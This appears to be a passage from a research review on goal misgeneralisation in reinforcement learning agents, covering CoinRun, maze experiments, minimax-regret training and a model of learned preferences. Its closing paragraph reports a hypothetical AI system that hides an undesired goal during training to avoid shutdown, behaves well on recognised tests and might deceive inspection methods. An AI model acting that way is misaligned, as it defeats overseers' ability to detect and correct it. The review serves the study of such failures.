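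The full method requires someone to know the likely proxy in advance, because they have to write the misleading description. It also worked less well on a more realistic task, where a model chose between five diagnoses after reading an artificial clinical case. In the training cases that included an early suggestion, the suggestion was right 70% of the time. When the test cases included a misleading suggestion, the method raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2%. The same model scored 68.2% without the suggestion, so a misleading suggestion still lowered its accuracy by 23 percentage points.

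## Can an agent learn a proxy for its goal?

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per input, a reinforcement learning agent takes a long series of actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. The target is whatever earns the reward, such as a coin. The proxy is something else the agent could have headed for in training and earned the same reward, such as the place where the coin always lay. In a new environment where the coin lies elsewhere, an agent that relies on the proxy may still avoid every obstacle but go to the wrong place.

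### Competence without the intended goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent earns little reward out of distribution because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. This differs from a loss of competence and from a wrongly specified reward, where the designers reward something they didn't want.

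| Failure | Does the agent still act competently? | Score on the reward as written |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of competence | No | Low |
| Wrongly specified reward | Yes | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | Low |

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022; not the group behind the slab experiments) describes two of these failures in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, often alongside a bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the bot with one that chose a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it through the obstacles and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the mistake.

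It can be hard to tell a proxy goal from a wrongly specified reward in a real system. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest that it had trained mostly on harmless questions, where an informative answer is also harmless. But OpenAI had told the people rating the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice.

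An agent can also bring about an unfamiliar situation through its own actions, which a classifier can't normally do. In another of their experiments, an agent gained reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. It was trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always worth collecting. In episodes of 200 steps after training, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, did not make this mistake.

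### Moving the coin

A proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, had set out how to look for such failures. Researchers would train an agent in an environment where several possible goals were almost indistinguishable, then test it in one where those goals called for different behavior. For example, a green arrow might mark the end of every training maze but lie somewhere else in the test mazes. An agent that walked straight to the arrow would have learned the wrong goal, while one that got lost would have lost its competence. The proposal recommended environments where proxies arise naturally, because an artificial one with two identical rewards would make an unsurprising demonstration.

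Langosco and colleagues used video games that generate a new level for each episode, so agents could not succeed by memorising a route.

| Game | What coincided in training | What changed in the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin and the right-hand end of the level | The coin's position | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze, with cheese | The cheese and the top right corner | The cheese's position | Went to the corner |
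| Maze, with a yellow line | The colour and shape of the goal | A yellow gem and a red line replaced it | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys and opening more chests | Keys outnumbered chests, instead of the reverse | Collected surplus keys before opening the last chests |

The coin and cheese tests are conflict probes because they separate an object from its usual place. The test with the gem and the red line is an unseen-value probe because neither gems nor red goals occurred in training. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

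An agent can touch the coin by accident on its way to the end. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents hit an invisible coin. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end hit the visible coin more often than the invisible one, so the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. Small variations helped less in the cheese maze, where agents still used location as a proxy until the cheese's position varied within quite a large region around the corner.

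### Why rare levels have little effect

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analysed how many such levels training needs. They call a level non-distinguishing if every optimal way of pursuing the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some optimal way of pursuing the proxy falls short of the best possible true reward by more than a chosen amount *C*. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share *α* of training levels and a larger share *β* of deployment levels are distinguishing.

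Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1 and lies away from the corner in one training level out of 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average reward. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so it may well stop at such a policy. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment levels, the same mouse can lose 0.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever *α* is no larger than the error allowed in training, some policy is good enough in training but pursues the proxy in deployment. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which policy training finds depends on its implicit bias, much as it does with rare counterexamples in supervised learning.

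Their remedy replaces average reward with regret, the difference between the best reward possible in a level and the reward the agent gets:

regret = best possible reward − agent's reward

An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains to minimize that worst-case regret. The mouse has a regret of 1 on every level where it misses the cheese, and the adversary can fill the training with those levels, so the mouse can no longer keep the proxy just because they are rare. If the agent can see which level it is in, a perfect policy has no regret on any level. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most 0.01 therefore loses at most 0.01 on average under any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment.

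The researchers tested this in three simple grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training, which samples levels from that distribution, needed about 10% distinguishing levels in a cheese-in-the-corner maze and in a version of keys and chests, but only about 1% when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

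Every regret-based method tested succeeded in the corner maze at a share of 1%. The best one stored levels with high regret, edited them to make similar ones, and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It succeeded in all three environments at every share above zero, even 1 level in 100,000.

The methods without that exact calculation failed when distinguishing levels became too rare. An adversary can't replay a level it has never found, and the edits in the main experiments could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, training prevented the failure even when it started with no distinguishing levels.

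Estimating regret is also difficult. When the methods did not calculate regret exactly, they used the highest reward the agent had achieved in a level in place of the highest possible reward. If an agent has only opened one of three chests and still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although it could do much better. In keys and chests, this error made the level-editing method perform worse than ordinary training.

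The guarantee also requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers' rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases, and an adversary that seeks out such levels could then amplify the designers' mistake.

### Two objects in a maze

The experiments so far each tested one proxy chosen in advance. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict a set of preferences from an agent's training history. They trained 298 agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object, and some mazes also contained a distractor that earned nothing. In the tests, each maze held two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes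 per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained to reach.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score, as in chess ratings, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had never had to rank such objects.

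Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Agents kept their preferences from the first stage after the second. For instance, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to favour that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

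To explain these patterns, Brown and Young adapted an idea from associative learning, the psychology of how animals link cues to outcomes. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. In their model, each object has a value *v*, the sum of the values of its features, and an agent alone with the object reaches it with probability

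e^*v*/(1 + e^*v*)

Training raises the values of the goal's features until *v* reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1, every value starts at zero and all features are equally easy to learn.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.5, so only the remaining 0.5 is split between the color red and the cross shape. The cross shape ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage, much as in gradient starvation.

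In the full model, agents can also learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. If one feature has three times the salience of the other, it receives nine times the value, just as gradient descent produced *t* + 9*p* for the two-point data.

The researchers measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones.

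| Prediction for training histories left out of the fit | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for both objects and neither | 0.368 |
| Model using only the last training stage | 0.207 |
| Model ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 |
| Full model | 0.153 |

The first stage clearly matters, but knowing which stage came first adds very little on average. The model also worked on two-stage training, although it was fitted only to single-stage agents. Its error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assuming equal chances and 0.092 for scores fitted directly to each agent's choices. The model picked the preferred object 87.7% of the time, but this figure is not comparable with the 89.7% for unseen pairs because it comes from agents that were part of the fit.

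Brown and Young used one architecture and one random seed per training history, so their results can't show how much the preferences would change if the same training were repeated.

### Is "goal" the right word?

An agent that runs to the right arguably doesn't have a goal in any rich sense, and Shah, Varma and colleagues partly accept this. Their definition requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well. The agent need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it. The definition therefore covers a language model whose prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknown variables. Given a sum with no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. They describe its goal as asking at least one question, but copying the pattern of the examples seems to explain the behaviour just as well.

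Langosco and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which compares how well two hypotheses explain an agent's path. The first is that the agent was heading for a particular square, and the second is that it was reacting to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule. The first hypothesis had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

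An agent that is clearly heading somewhere may not have one consistent goal. The CoinRun network had two outputs, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were high near the end wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times it reached it. The actor's behavior therefore fits a goal of moving right better than the goal of reaching the wall that the critic's estimates suggest.

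Further tests also make the colour preference in the maze look less like a goal. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. Most of the first 100 preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. But when the test line was green instead of red, many agents with the same training preferred the line, as if they had learned shape.

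A likely reason is that a digital image stores yellow as red plus green. An agent can detect a yellow line through either channel, and the random seed can affect which one it uses. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so the channel explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference. An experimenter who tested only red lines would have concluded that the agents pursue yellow things and wrongly predicted what many of them do when the line is green.

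Moving the coin can show which of two named goals better predicts an agent's behaviour, and whether its skills survive the change. Further tests can rule out rival descriptions, as the permeable wall did for the actor. But these tests don't show whether the network represents a goal internally or searches for ways to achieve it. The Alignment Forum proposal assumed that an agent's goal could generalise wrongly only if the agent performed such a search. Langosco and colleagues and Shah, Varma and colleagues both argue that the search isn't necessary.

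The tests also don't show whether the agent could pursue the intended goal, which is part of Shah, Varma and colleagues' definition. They provisionally call a model capable of a task if it can do the task well after a change of prompt or a little further training, compared with what learning the task from scratch would take. An experimenter would have to test this separately, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its actions.

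Shah, Varma and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system that has an undesired goal but behaves well throughout training because it knows its developers might otherwise shut it down. If it recognised a probe as a test, it could behave well there too. They suggest using methods that examine the system's internal computation, but warn that it might learn to deceive these as well.
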